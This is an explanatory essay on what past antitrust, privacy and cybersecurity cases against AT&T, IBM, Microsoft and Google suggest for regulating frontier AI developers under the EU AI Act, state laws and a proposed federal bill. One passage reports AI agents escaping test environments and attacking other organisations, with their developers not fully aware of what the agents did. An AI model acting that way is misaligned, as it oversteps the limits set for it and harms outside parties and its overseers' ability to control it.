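# Past antitrust, data-protection and cybersecurity regulation of technology firms as precedent for governing AI developers

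## What are these three kinds of regulation, and why compare them with rules for AI developers?

Governments regulate large technology firms mainly through three bodies of law. Antitrust law, called competition law in Europe, prohibits monopolisation, harmful mergers and agreements that restrain competition. Data-protection law limits what a firm may do with information about identifiable people. Cybersecurity regulation covers how well a firm protects its systems and products from intruders, and whom it must tell about a breach. Antitrust is by far the oldest of the three. The main US statute, the Sherman Act, dates from 1890, while the first data-protection laws came in the 1970s and most cybersecurity rules after 2000.

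Lawmakers are writing rules for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, and both supporters and opponents of these rules cite earlier regulation of technology firms. CSIS's *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking*, a 2023 essay from a Washington research institute, found as many failures as successes in that earlier regulation, so either side can find a precedent for its position.

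The table sets out the basic differences. The GDPR in it is the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law since 2018.

| | Antitrust | Data protection | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | A dominant firm or a cartel raises prices, cuts output or slows innovation | A firm collects, uses or shares personal information in ways that people did not agree to or cannot control | Intruders steal data, stop services or use one firm's weak product to attack others |
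| Main enforcers | US: Justice Department, Federal Trade Commission (FTC), state attorneys general. EU: European Commission, national competition authorities | US: FTC, state attorneys general. EU: national privacy authorities | US: FTC, state attorneys general, regulators of single industries. EU: mainly national authorities |
| Before or after harm | Mostly after, except for merger review | Duties apply from the start, but cases usually follow a complaint or a leak | Both: security standards apply before, breach reports and lawsuits come after |
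| Sanctions | Forced sales, conduct orders, blocked mergers, damages; EU fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover | Orders to stop using data or to delete it; GDPR fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | Orders to repair weak security, fines, damages |

The FTC enforces all three kinds of regulation. Its main power is Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair or deceptive business practices and unfair methods of competition. The agency has used these bans against monopolists, firms that broke their privacy promises and firms with careless security.

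The three kinds of regulation define harm very differently. US antitrust law usually looks for harm to consumer welfare, which a former FTC commissioner quoted by CSIS broke down into higher prices, reduced output and decreased innovation. This standard is hard to apply to free services, and in 2023 the US authorities revised their merger guidelines to allow for evidence other than price. Data-protection law requires no market analysis, and it can be broken by a village clinic as well as by a search engine. Cybersecurity failures often harm people who never dealt with the firm whose product failed. In the United States these people have little recourse, because federal law and the courts have left software makers' liability poorly defined.

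### Remedies and timing

Many cases against technology firms end in a settlement. A binding settlement between a government and a firm is called a consent decree when a court enters it and a consent order when an agency does. Breaking either is itself a violation, so the enforcer can seek a penalty without proving the original case.

A structural remedy changes who owns what, as when a court makes an online marketplace sell its delivery business. A behavioural remedy leaves ownership alone and tells the firm what it must or must not do. For example, the court could make the marketplace offer rival sellers the same delivery terms as its own brand. A sale needs little supervision once it has gone through, but somebody has to check the delivery terms for as long as the order lasts.

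*Ex ante* rules are set in advance and impose duties that apply before anyone has proved a violation, while *ex post* enforcement means prosecution afterwards. Antitrust is mostly *ex post*, but there are exceptions. To stop a merger under US law, the authorities need only show that it may substantially lessen competition. The EU's Digital Markets Act goes further and binds "gatekeepers", the large platforms that the Commission designates, to a fixed list of duties. A rule can also be *ex ante* on paper and *ex post* in practice. The GDPR's duties bind a firm from its first day, but if the authority investigates only after a leak, the people whose data leaked have gained little from those duties applying in advance.

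### Why people make the comparison

Several AI developers have already faced regulation of this kind. Google, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon all build AI models, and all four have been defendants in antitrust cases. But OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the leading frontier developers, are much younger and have a far shorter regulatory history.

The regulators also overlap. The European Commission enforces EU antitrust law, the EU's AI Act as it applies to general-purpose models, and the Digital Services Act, which covers illegal content on large platforms. An AI Act ban on systems that generate non-consensual sexual imagery took effect on 2 December 2026. According to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), the Commission used the Digital Services Act that same day to ask Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about such apps on their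 services. National privacy authorities apply the GDPR to AI developers as they do to any firm that handles personal data.

A familiar regulator could either strengthen or weaken the rules on AI developers. In the United States, the FTC voted 2 to 0 in July 2026 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement about preemption, the rule by which federal law displaces state law. Under the statement, a law like Colorado's AI Act would give way wherever it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, replied that the FTC has no authority to preempt state law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

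The better reason for the comparison is probably that firms in all three fields know more than their regulators and often have an incentive to keep it that way. Antitrust authorities rely on a firm's internal experiments comparing two versions of a product, because these can show that the firm understood how its conduct would affect competition. In cybersecurity, CSIS points to a federal programme for sharing intelligence about threats. Many businesses signed up, but a 2020 inspector general's report found that few had shared anything useful. Firms held back because they feared punishment or damage to their reputation.

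AI regulators have already met the same problem. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that AI agents, which are models that act on their own through software tools, had got out of test environments and attacked other organisations. Henna Virkkunen, the European commissioner for technology, told journalists in Lisbon that the companies had filed incident reports, but that Brussels lacked full information and had learned of some cases from the press. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), she added that the companies sometimes do not know what their agents are doing. A duty to report cannot reveal incidents that a company has not noticed. In this respect AI looks more like cybersecurity, where an intruder can remain in a network for months undetected, than like antitrust, where the firm at least knows which contracts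 it signed.

### The AI measures of 2025 and 2026

Six measures recur in the later sections. Their status here is that of early December 2026.

The EU AI Act is a general statute on AI that also puts duties on providers of general-purpose models. Since August 2025 these providers have had to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content, according to The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Providers of very capable models must also have outside experts test them. The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). The EU has postponed the Act's separate duties for "high-risk" uses, such as recruitment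 and credit scoring, to December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, to August 2028.

Enforcement is at an early stage. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* cited unnamed people who expected formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent questions and was assessing the replies.

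California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, issue transparency reports on new models and report serious incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act requires the same frameworks and transparency reports and uses California's definition of catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. According to the legal briefing *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, it takes effect on 1 January 2027, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will write the detailed rules.

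Illinois' SB 315 is another state measure on frontier AI safety. The legislature had passed it by June 2026, when the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compared state laws with a federal draft. By July, the sponsors of a federal bill were listing it with the California and New York laws among the statutes their bill would displace.

That bill is the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced on 23 July 2026. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), it would cover any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. All covered developers would have to report incidents. Those that earn and spend more would have heavier duties, with annual audits for large developers and continuous outside assessment for the very largest. The Secretary of Commerce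 could suspend a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning roughly a foreseeable risk of 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage, in one incident.

Congress has not passed the bill, and its terms are still changing. The July version would have stopped states from imposing their own new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on developers. On 19 November Trahan released an outline that switches to floor preemption, which would leave stricter state laws in force. Ten days later, Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) noted that the full text had not been released. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes. Unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors will have to start again in January, with Democratic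 majorities in both chambers and a Republican president. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes rival proposals that range from requiring a shutdown capability to banning the release of superintelligent systems.

Federal preemption matters for the use of precedent because it affects how many different rules can be tried. At a panel in December, Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, defended the states as places to test different approaches and objected to a three-year bar on state rules. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, replied that conflicting state requirements burden smaller businesses most.

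The White House accord of 29 September 2026 is a voluntary agreement between President Trump and six companies on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it names no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. On 3 December the signatories (Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX) agreed on some deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists 31 December 2026 for an internal team and an external auditor, and 31 January 2027 for minimum internal standards. The companies also "will aim" to hold a first review by an independent board committee by 31 January.

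None of the six measures changes who owns a firm. They resemble behavioural remedies in antitrust, and the privacy and security rules that require a firm to write a plan and let someone inspect it. Evidence on whether inspectors find problems is therefore more relevant to them than evidence on breakups.

### A test for a precedent

The fact that an older rule existed, or that a firm paid a large fine under it, is weak evidence for copying it. Four questions help identify the useful precedents.

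1. What did the rule aim at? A privacy law that leaves a monopoly standing has not failed at its own job.
2. What changed afterwards? The change has to be in what firms did or in how much harm people suffered. A new compliance department is weak evidence of either.
3. Did the rule cause the change? This usually takes a comparison with firms, places or years that the rule did not reach. It applies to failures too, because a harm that stayed level might have doubled without the rule.
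4. Is that cause present among AI developers? A rule can work well for a reason that has no counterpart in their business.

A law may cause only part of the change that follows it, as an invented example shows. Suppose thieves keep breaking into the servers of parking apps to learn where people leave their cars. To reduce these thefts, a country passes a law that makes every app delete its parking records after 30 days and lets an inspector search for older ones. Over three years, thefts of data fall from 100 a year to 50. But in the country next door, which has no such law, they fall from 100 to 60 over the same period, because phone makers have begun to encrypt location data. On that comparison, the law accounts for about 10 of the 50 fewer thefts a year. The true figure may be higher, since an app that operates in both countries may well delete its records in both, which would reduce thefts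 next door too.

Deletion worked because old parking records were worth almost nothing to the apps and an inspector could check compliance in an afternoon. Much of what a thief would want from an AI developer is the trained model, which the developer cannot delete without giving up its product. The parking law would therefore be a poor precedent for protecting models, though it may well be a good one for protecting the developer's old chat logs.

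## What did the cases against AT&T, IBM and Microsoft achieve?

The best evidence on antitrust remedies comes from two cases against AT&T, which ran most of the US telephone network until 1984. The first ended in an order to share patents and the second in a breakup, so researchers can study a behavioural and a structural remedy in the same industry. The effects of the cases against IBM and Microsoft are harder to judge, because neither case ended in a breakup and much of what people credit to them is things the firms decided not to do.

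### The patent licences of 1956

AT&T and its subsidiaries, known as the Bell System, owned 85% of the country's local telephone facilities and nearly all the long-distance ones. They also owned Bell Laboratories, whose researchers invented the transistor, and Western Electric, which had over 90% of the US market for telephone equipment because it supplied Bell's own phone companies. In 1949 the Justice Department sued to separate Western Electric from AT&T. The Defense Department, which relied on Bell Labs for military research, lobbied against the split, and the attorney general eventually asked AT&T to suggest concessions that would cause it "no real injury".

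The consent decree of January 1956 broadly followed AT&T's suggestions. The company kept Western Electric but had to license its existing patents free of charge and any later ones at a reasonable royalty. It also had to stay out of every business except telecommunications.

Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues (2017), in *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation*, used the decree to test whether a dominant firm's patents hold back other inventors. The decree had opened up 7,820 patents, 1.3% of all US patents then in force. The researchers matched those published before the lawsuit with other firms' patents from the same year and technology class, with the same number of earlier citations. Inventors who build on an existing patent have to cite it, so new citations from other companies give a rough count of follow-on inventions.

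Citations to the two groups moved together until 1954. Bell's patents began to receive more citations in 1955, when firms could already foresee the settlement, and continued to do so until about 1960, when the average patent in the sample expired. Over those years they received 17% more citations than they would otherwise have had. A general boom in Bell's fields probably does not explain the increase, because four large companies that already had access to the patents did not start citing them more.

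Young, small firms and lone inventors gained most. Their citations rose by 32%, compared with about 6% for everyone else. But almost none of the increase came from telephone equipment, the market the lawsuit was about. Anyone could now build a telephone using Bell's patents, but Bell's phone companies refused to connect it. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020), the published version of the paper, also found a lasting increase only outside telecommunications.

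So the decree did not achieve its purpose, but it did a lot of good elsewhere. Gordon Moore, co-founder of the chip maker Intel, later called the 1949 lawsuit one of the most important developments for the commercial semiconductor industry.

The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. *Antitrust, Patents, and Cumulative Innovation*, another paper on the decree, puts the increase in citations at 7%. Patent examiners also add some of the citations, which makes the count noisy.

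Free licensing could have discouraged Bell from doing research. Bell did build slightly less on its own patents after the decree, but the fall was smaller than the increase at other firms. Its laboratories kept growing, probably because regulators set Bell's prices to give it a return on whatever it invested. Bell could also charge other firms to license any patent issued after the decree.

### The breakup of 1984

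By the 1970s other firms wanted to sell long-distance calls and telephone equipment, and they complained that AT&T would not connect them to its local networks. The Justice Department sued AT&T again in 1974. On 8 January 1982 AT&T agreed to give up its local phone companies, which became seven independent regional firms, the "Baby Bells", at the start of 1984.

The decree also required the new firms to give every long-distance carrier equal access to their networks, and barred them from making telephone equipment or selling long-distance service. According to *Assessing the Effectiveness of Section 271 Five Years After the Telecommunications Act*, the reason for the long-distance ban was that a company with a local monopoly would have had a reason to give its long-distance rivals worse connections.

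The share of equipment that Bell's companies bought from Western Electric fell from 92% in 1982 to 58% in 1986, according to figures in *The Breakup of the Bell System and its Impact on US Innovation* (Watzinger and Schnitzer, 2022). The number of firms making telephone equipment rose from 259 in 1982 to 403 in 1987.

To measure the effect on invention, Watzinger and Schnitzer counted US inventors' patents in 232 narrow technology groups where Bell had been active before the lawsuit. They compared these with 6,144 groups in the same branches of technology where Bell had not. The two sets followed the same trend until 1982. From then until 1990, patenting in Bell's groups was 19% higher than expected from the comparison groups, with a 95% confidence interval of 7% to 31%. That is about 1,065 extra patents a year, or 2.6% of all US patents.

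About half the increase came from firms that already held patents in the same branch of technology, and 37% from firms that had never patented before. A breakup may therefore do the most good where capable rivals are ready to enter. Inventors also spread out over a wider range of technologies, which suggests that Bell had been trying too few approaches. Bell had also sometimes withheld inventions. A Bell Labs engineer built an answering machine in 1934, but AT&T's managers kept it secret because they feared people would make fewer calls if someone might be recording them.

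Many people at the time worried that the breakup would ruin Bell Labs. Bell's successor companies filed about 24% fewer patents than Watzinger and Schnitzer would have expected without the breakup, but they filed more highly cited patents than expected. This is the weakest part of the study, because it estimates what an intact Bell would have patented from a weighted average of other companies, and IBM makes up 49% of that average. The government dropped its case against IBM the same day AT&T settled. If IBM patented more once it was free of the lawsuit, the study overstates the fall in Bell's patenting.

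Patents show that something new was invented, but they are weak evidence of whether anyone wanted to buy it. Firms that suddenly face competition may also patent more of what they would have invented anyway. To check this, the study looked at research budgets. Telecommunications firms outside the Bell System increased their research spending from about 4% of sales to about 6%, which is hard to explain by a greater tendency to patent.

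The study cannot separate the effect of the breakup from that of the equal-access duty that came with it, so the 19% reflects both. There are also very few cases to compare it with, because this was the only breakup of a monopolist under the Sherman Act's monopolisation section in a hundred years. For the earlier breakup of Standard Oil in 1911, the same method gives a rise of about 15% in oil-related patents. ProMarket's *When Considering Breaking Up Big Tech We Should Look Back to AT&T* (2023), an article on the same research, still recommends a breakup only where its benefits are substantial and no cheaper remedy would achieve them.

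Milder remedies had already been tried in this industry. The federal telephone regulator had spent decades trying to open these markets with conduct rules, but neither those rules nor the 1956 licences had opened them. The increase after 1982 was in addition to whatever those measures had achieved.

### IBM: thirteen years and no verdict

The Justice Department sued IBM in January 1969 for monopolising general-purpose computers and asked for a breakup. IBM took some 70% of the revenue in that market. Wu (2023), in *Tech Dominance and the Policeman at the Elbow*, sets out the main accusations. IBM included software in the price of its machines, which left little room for independent software firms. It allegedly built "fighting machines" to frighten off rivals rather than to make a profit, and announced products that it did not expect to deliver on time.

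The trial did not begin until 1975 and lasted six years. One government witness testified for more than six months. On 8 January 1982 the department dropped the case as "without merit".

The case against IBM may have been a waste. If new technology would have weakened the company's dominance anyway, the lawsuit added only legal bills. Stapp (2020), in *The Ghosts of Antitrust Past*, describes a lawsuit whose scope kept expanding while it dragged on. *End of Action on I.B.M. Follows Erosion of its Dominant Position*, a news report on the dismissal, noted that IBM had lost much of its hold on the industry since the filing.

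Wu disagrees. He argues that IBM behaved better because the lawsuit kept it under scrutiny. It began to price software separately, which made room for an independent software industry. When it launched its personal computer in 1981, it avoided exclusive contracts with suppliers, and it never tried to buy Microsoft, which supplied the operating system. Wu also quotes a journalist's account in which lawyers decided what people could say in meetings, nobody could talk about IBM's market share, and engineers could not buy a competitor's machine to see how it worked.

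However, a monopolist's caution can also hurt its customers. Levy and Welzer (1985) argue in *System Error* that the lawsuit against IBM raised computer prices. A firm that expects a court to cut its market share has less reason to keep that share by charging low prices, and losing customers even helps its case in court. IBM's share of the revenue of the hundred largest US data-processing firms fell from 50% in 1968 to 31% in 1979, then recovered to about 36% by 1983, once its prospects in court had improved. IBM charged more than its rivals for comparable mainframes in 1967 and 1971, but about 20% less in 1981–83.

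The share figures fit this theory better than the prices do. IBM's estimated premium was already 30% to 40% in 1967, two years before the lawsuit, and the 1971 estimates are no higher. The lawsuit may have kept IBM's prices high, but there is little sign that filing it raised them. The later discount also comes from a separate study that used different methods.

Both sides agree that the case made IBM more timid, but they disagree about whether anyone benefited.

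IBM announced separate prices for its software in June 1969, five months after the government sued and about two years after the investigation began. The threat of a breakup may well have caused the change, though IBM also had a commercial reason, because software was becoming expensive to write. Either way, the next twelve years of litigation could not have caused it.

IBM's pricing became aggressive as soon as it expected to win the lawsuit, which suggests that the case had been holding it back. But IBM went on selling software separately even after the case ended in 1982. By then, customers and software firms had got used to the arrangement.

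The hardest evidence to get is a comparison with similar decisions that the lawsuit did not affect, or internal records of why IBM decided as it did. The personal computer shows why such evidence is needed. Fear of the Justice Department would explain why IBM bought its parts and software from outsiders on loose terms, but so would haste, since IBM was entering the market late and wanted a product quickly. A memo in which a lawyer advised against an exclusive contract with Microsoft would be much stronger evidence than arguments about the firm's general mood.

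### Microsoft: from breakup order to conduct decree

In May 1998 the Justice Department and a group of states sued Microsoft, whose Windows operating system ran on more than 90% of personal computers. Programmers wrote for Windows because most people used it, and the large supply of programs kept people using it. The plaintiffs argued that Netscape's web browser and the Java programming language could eventually weaken this advantage by letting one program run on any operating system. The complaint accused Microsoft of stopping them by restricting what PC makers could install, striking exclusive deals with internet providers and tying its own browser to Windows.

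An earlier settlement complicated the dispute over Microsoft's browser. According to *United States v. Microsoft*, a critique of the case, a 1995 decree had explicitly allowed Microsoft to add any functionality to its operating system. The company could therefore reasonably believe that it was allowed to add a browser.

Judge Thomas Penfield Jackson ruled against Microsoft in April 2000. In June he ordered it to split into one company for operating systems and another for everything else. The government called this a "surgical cut" that would interfere with the business as little as possible. The paper *United States v. Microsoft* rejects the comparison with AT&T because AT&T had plenty of managers to run the pieces. It also takes competitors' enthusiasm for the split as a sign of how much disruption they expected.

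Microsoft was never broken up. In June 2001 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the finding that the company had illegally protected its monopoly, but it threw out other parts of the judgment and cancelled the breakup order. The trial judge had held no hearing on the disputed facts about remedies, and had talked to reporters in secret while the case was still going on.

The more lasting part of the ruling is its test for breakups, which judges have since applied to Google. The court could find Microsoft liable if its conduct seemed reasonably capable of helping to preserve the monopoly. Nobody can prove what Netscape would have become, and a stricter rule would reward firms for crushing rivals early. But for a breakup the court wanted "a clearer indication of a significant causal connection" between the illegal conduct and the firm's market power. Without one, the usual remedy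 is an order to stop the conduct. If Windows would have stayed dominant without the misconduct because most programs ran on it, a breakup would take away something Microsoft had not gained illegally. Nobody had to prove such a connection in AT&T's case because the company had agreed to its breakup.

The government gave up on a breakup in September 2001 and settled that November. The resulting decree, which a court approved in 2002, banned Microsoft from punishing PC makers that promoted rival software. It also made Microsoft license its communication protocols, the rules by which a Windows PC exchanges data with a server. Other companies could then build servers that worked with Windows PCs as well as Microsoft's own did, and perhaps create a new rival to Windows.

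Many of the protocols Microsoft had to license had no usable documentation, and the details were in the source code and engineers' memories. The first versions of the documentation were so poor that Microsoft agreed in 2006 to start again, while a committee of outside experts kept finding errors. The court was in effect supervising software development, and William Page and Seldon Childers titled their 2007 article on the programme *Software Development as an Antitrust Remedy*. The decree was due to expire in 2007, but the documentation problems helped keep parts of it in force until May 2011, and the licences produced no rival to Windows.

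The European Commission had similar trouble getting Microsoft to comply. In 2004 it fined the company €497 million and ordered it to share information that rival servers needed. It fined Microsoft twice more for not doing so properly, €280.5 million in 2006 and €899 million in 2008, although a court later reduced the 2008 fine to €860 million. The order eventually had some effect. In late 2007 the developers of Samba, free software that lets other servers work with Windows PCs, got the documentation for a one-off payment of €10,000. Another part of the 2004 decision, which required Microsoft to offer a version of Windows without its media player, achieved almost nothing. Microsoft could sell that version at the same price as the full one, and hardly anyone bought it.

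In 2009 Microsoft promised the European Commission that it would show European Windows users a screen offering a choice of browsers for five years. From May 2011 to July 2012, a Windows update left the screen out for about 15 million users, which Microsoft blamed on a technical error. The Commission had left Microsoft to report on its own compliance and did not notice the omission for more than a year. In 2013 it fined Microsoft €561 million.

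### Did the Microsoft case make room for Google?

People often say that without the lawsuit against Microsoft there would have been no Google. In the early 2000s most people reached Google through Microsoft's browser. Microsoft could have steered them to its own search engine or pressured PC makers not to promote Google, much as it had done to Netscape. They argue that Microsoft held back because it was first in court and then under a decree, as Wu argues IBM had done before it.

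There is some evidence that the case restrained Microsoft. In 2007 Google complained that the latest version of Windows put rival desktop-search programs at a disadvantage, and Microsoft agreed to change it after talks with the decree's enforcers. Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder, said in 2019 that the case had distracted him and that Microsoft would otherwise have won the market for phone operating systems, which Google's Android now leads. But he had an obvious interest in blaming the lawsuit for a business failure.

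The 2007 episode cannot explain Google's rise, because Google was already the leading search engine by then. In Google's early years Microsoft took its search results from other companies, and it launched its own search engine only in 2005. If Microsoft's managers did not yet think search was worth much, they had no reason to block Google, even without a court case. The lawsuit probably did preserve some options for Google later. Showing that it made Google possible would require records of a plan to block Google that Microsoft dropped on legal advice.

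### What carries over to AI

The 1956 decree is a good precedent for compulsory licensing in markets where the owner of the technology does not also control the customers. The telephone makers of 1956 had a licence but nobody to sell to. An AI start-up with a free licence to a leading model could end up in the same position, because it would still need computing power and a way to reach users, and it might have to get both from the model's owner or one of its partners.

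Patents were also unusually easy to share, because a patent is already public and a licence only adds permission to use it. Much of what an AI developer knows is in trained models and unpublished methods. An order to share these would resemble Microsoft's protocol programme more than the 1956 decree. It could also spread dangerous capabilities, and nobody can recall a model once others have copied it. The effect on research is also harder to predict, because AI developers, unlike Bell, have no regulator that guarantees a return on their spending.

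The IBM case suggests that an investigation can change a firm's behaviour long before any verdict, so the Commission's inquiries into OpenAI and Anthropic may already be having some effect. That would be welcome if it led a developer to delay a risky release. But IBM's lawyers also stopped people from talking about the facts the government wanted to know. If lawyers at an AI developer discourage engineers from writing down safety problems, an investigation could make those problems harder for both the regulator and the company to find.

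A technical duty that works would be the hardest thing to copy. Microsoft's duty to document its protocols had a practical test, which was whether a competent programmer could build a working server from the documents, but it still took most of a decade. A duty to keep a model safe has no test that simple. Even a narrower duty, such as the shutdown capability that some members of Congress want, would have to specify which copies of a model must stop, how quickly, and whether that includes copies on other companies' servers. Someone would then have to test it. Even the browser choice screen, which was about as simple as a technical duty can be, went missing, and any Commission official with a newly updated PC could have discovered this.

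## What have the recent cases against Google and Meta achieved?

The US government has won two monopolisation cases against Google since 2024 and lost one against Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. It asked for a breakup in all three and got none. The judges in both Google cases ordered behavioural remedies instead, and by mid-November 2026 the duties most likely to help rivals had not begun. The cases are therefore good evidence of how judges choose remedies in a fast-moving industry, but there is hardly any evidence yet on whether those remedies work.

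### Google Search

The Justice Department sued Google in October 2020. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that the company had illegally maintained its monopolies in general search and in the text ads that appear with search results. Google had paid Apple, Mozilla, phone makers and mobile carriers to make its search engine the default, on terms that in practice shut out rivals. These deals were worth over $26 billion in 2021, according to PPC Land's *Google must disclose ad auction changes in transparency ruling*.

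Defaults matter because most people never change them. Google therefore received most searches and could use people's clicks to improve its results. Better results brought in more users and more advertising money, which Google could spend on the next round of default deals. Bing and DuckDuckGo never got enough searches to catch up.

Mehta published his remedies opinion on 2 September 2025. The two sides disagreed about what it meant, so he issued a second opinion with the final judgment on 5 December, according to Winston & Strawn's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v. Google* (2025). The judgment runs for six years and has four main parts:

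- Google may not sign exclusive distribution contracts for its search engine. It may still pay to be the default, but each such contract must expire within a year, so that rivals can bid again.
- Google must give qualified competitors some of its search data, including data on how users interact with results. DLA Piper's *Federal court orders remedies in Google antitrust case* (2025) notes that advertising data is exempt.
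- Google must supply competitors with its search results and text ads on ordinary commercial terms. This is called syndication, and it lets a new search engine offer good results while it builds its own technology.
- Google must disclose material changes to its ad auctions.

Mehta refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, or to order a sale of the Android operating system if the other remedies failed. He also refused to ban payments for defaults, because phone makers and browser developers depend on the money. A ban might have made Google richer, since it would have kept the $26 billion and many users would have chosen its search engine anyway. State enforcers reply that without a ban Google remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults with the fruits of yesterday's anticompetitive conduct" (quoted in Dreid, 2026, *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*). A rival that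 earns far less from each search cannot match Google's bid, so a yearly auction does little to help it.

"The emergence of GenAI changed the course of this case," Mehta wrote, according to Cloudwards' *Google Avoids Harshest Measures In Landmark Antitrust Case*. Investors were putting hundreds of billions of dollars into products that might replace ordinary search, and he saw less need for a drastic remedy if these products could challenge Google on their own. But he acknowledged that no rival had yet taken market share from Google, and said he would reconsider a payment ban if his remedies did not substantially restore competition. MLex, a regulatory news service, objected that the market may have moved on by the time a court acts.

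The evidence since then is mixed. In the third quarter of 2026, Google's searches grew at their fastest annual rate in five years, and its search revenue rose 12% to $63.35 billion. Digiday's *Ad Tech Briefing* on these results nevertheless suggests that Google's lawyers were partly right about AI, because the company's AI search mode earns less from advertising than ordinary search does. But Google owns that mode, so its lower earnings don't show that users are leaving for a competitor.

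### Why rivals are still waiting for Google's data

Most of the Search judgment took effect on 3 February 2026, but by May Google still did not have to provide any data. A five-member technical committee had to work out the details first, and it had not set licence terms, privacy safeguards or criteria for who counts as a competitor, according to MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling, Says Apple Chose Its Search Engine*. These problems are hard, partly because people type their illnesses and their neighbours' names into search engines, and removing such details can make the data much less useful. AEI's *Google avoids breakup but faces new data sharing requirements* had raised the same questions soon after the ruling.

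The delays continued into October, when Google told the court that enforcers were demanding more than the judgment required. At a hearing on 30 October, Mehta said he was concerned about how long the preparations were taking, as Koenig reports in *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays* (2026).

Google wants the appeals court to exclude AI developers such as OpenAI, arguing that their products did not exist in the period the lawsuit covered and that they are succeeding without its help. But in November the technical committee told Mehta that Google could syndicate search results to AI companies while preventing "grounding", the use of those results as source material for a chatbot's answers (Koenig, *DOJ Experts Back AI Cos. Getting Syndicated Google Results*, 2026). That limit would rule out one of the main uses an AI company might have for the results.

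European rivals have a firmer date, January 2027, to start licensing Google's EU search data, provided they pass external audits, as Rijo reports in *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says* (2026).

In the United States, Google has appealed, and so have the Justice Department and the states. Google argues that Apple and Mozilla chose the better product, and that nobody has shown they would have picked a rival without the disputed contracts. The government plaintiffs want the appeals court to consider a payment ban. The court will hear the case in January 2027, according to Perlman's *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments* (2026).

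### Google's advertising technology

A website that sells advertising space uses a program called a publisher ad server to choose which ad to show. An ad exchange auctions the space while the page loads. Google owns a dominant product of each kind, the ad server DFP and the exchange AdX. The Justice Department sued Google over them in January 2023, and in April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had illegally acquired and maintained monopolies in both markets. She also ruled that Google had illegally tied the two products together by requiring publishers to use DFP if they wanted real-time bids from AdX.

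Brinkema announced her remedies on 2 September 2026 and unsealed the full 106-page opinion two weeks later. According to the National Law Review's summary, Google must end the tie and let AdX bid through rival ad servers on the same terms as through DFP. It must also connect its products to Prebid, free software that publishers use to collect bids from several exchanges. Publishers will be able to take their data to a competing ad server. For every ad that DFP serves, Google must also provide a file showing the candidate prices, any adjustments and why the winner won.

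The order also bans three auction practices. "First Look" let AdX buy space before other exchanges could bid, and "Last Look" let it see the best rival bid before making its own. Google had already given up both, according to AdExchanger's *Google And The DOJ Filed Their Proposed Final Judgments*. The third practice, Unified Pricing Rules, which Google still used, stopped publishers from setting a higher minimum price for AdX than for other exchanges. An expert for the government estimated that ending these rules alone would cut AdX's commission from 20% to about 16.6%, close to what rivals charge. The estimate is more credible because it hardly helped the government's argument that only a sale would be enough.

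The government wanted Google to sell AdX, publish the code that decides DFP's auctions and, if that was not enough, sell the rest of DFP too. Brinkema refused for four main reasons:

1. The government had not shown a strong enough causal link between the illegal conduct and the monopoly, which the Microsoft ruling of 2001 requires for a breakup. Google had also benefited from lawful investment, from the advertisers its search engine attracts and from acquisitions that regulators had cleared.
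2. There was no definite buyer for AdX.
3. AdX depends on Google systems with more than 100 million lines of code. Moving systems of similar size has taken five to eight years, whereas Google could carry out the behavioural remedies within 15 months.
4. She thought the government's real argument was distrust of Google and "an unrealistic desire for certainty". Courts presume that firms will obey their orders, and private lawsuits give Google another reason to do so.

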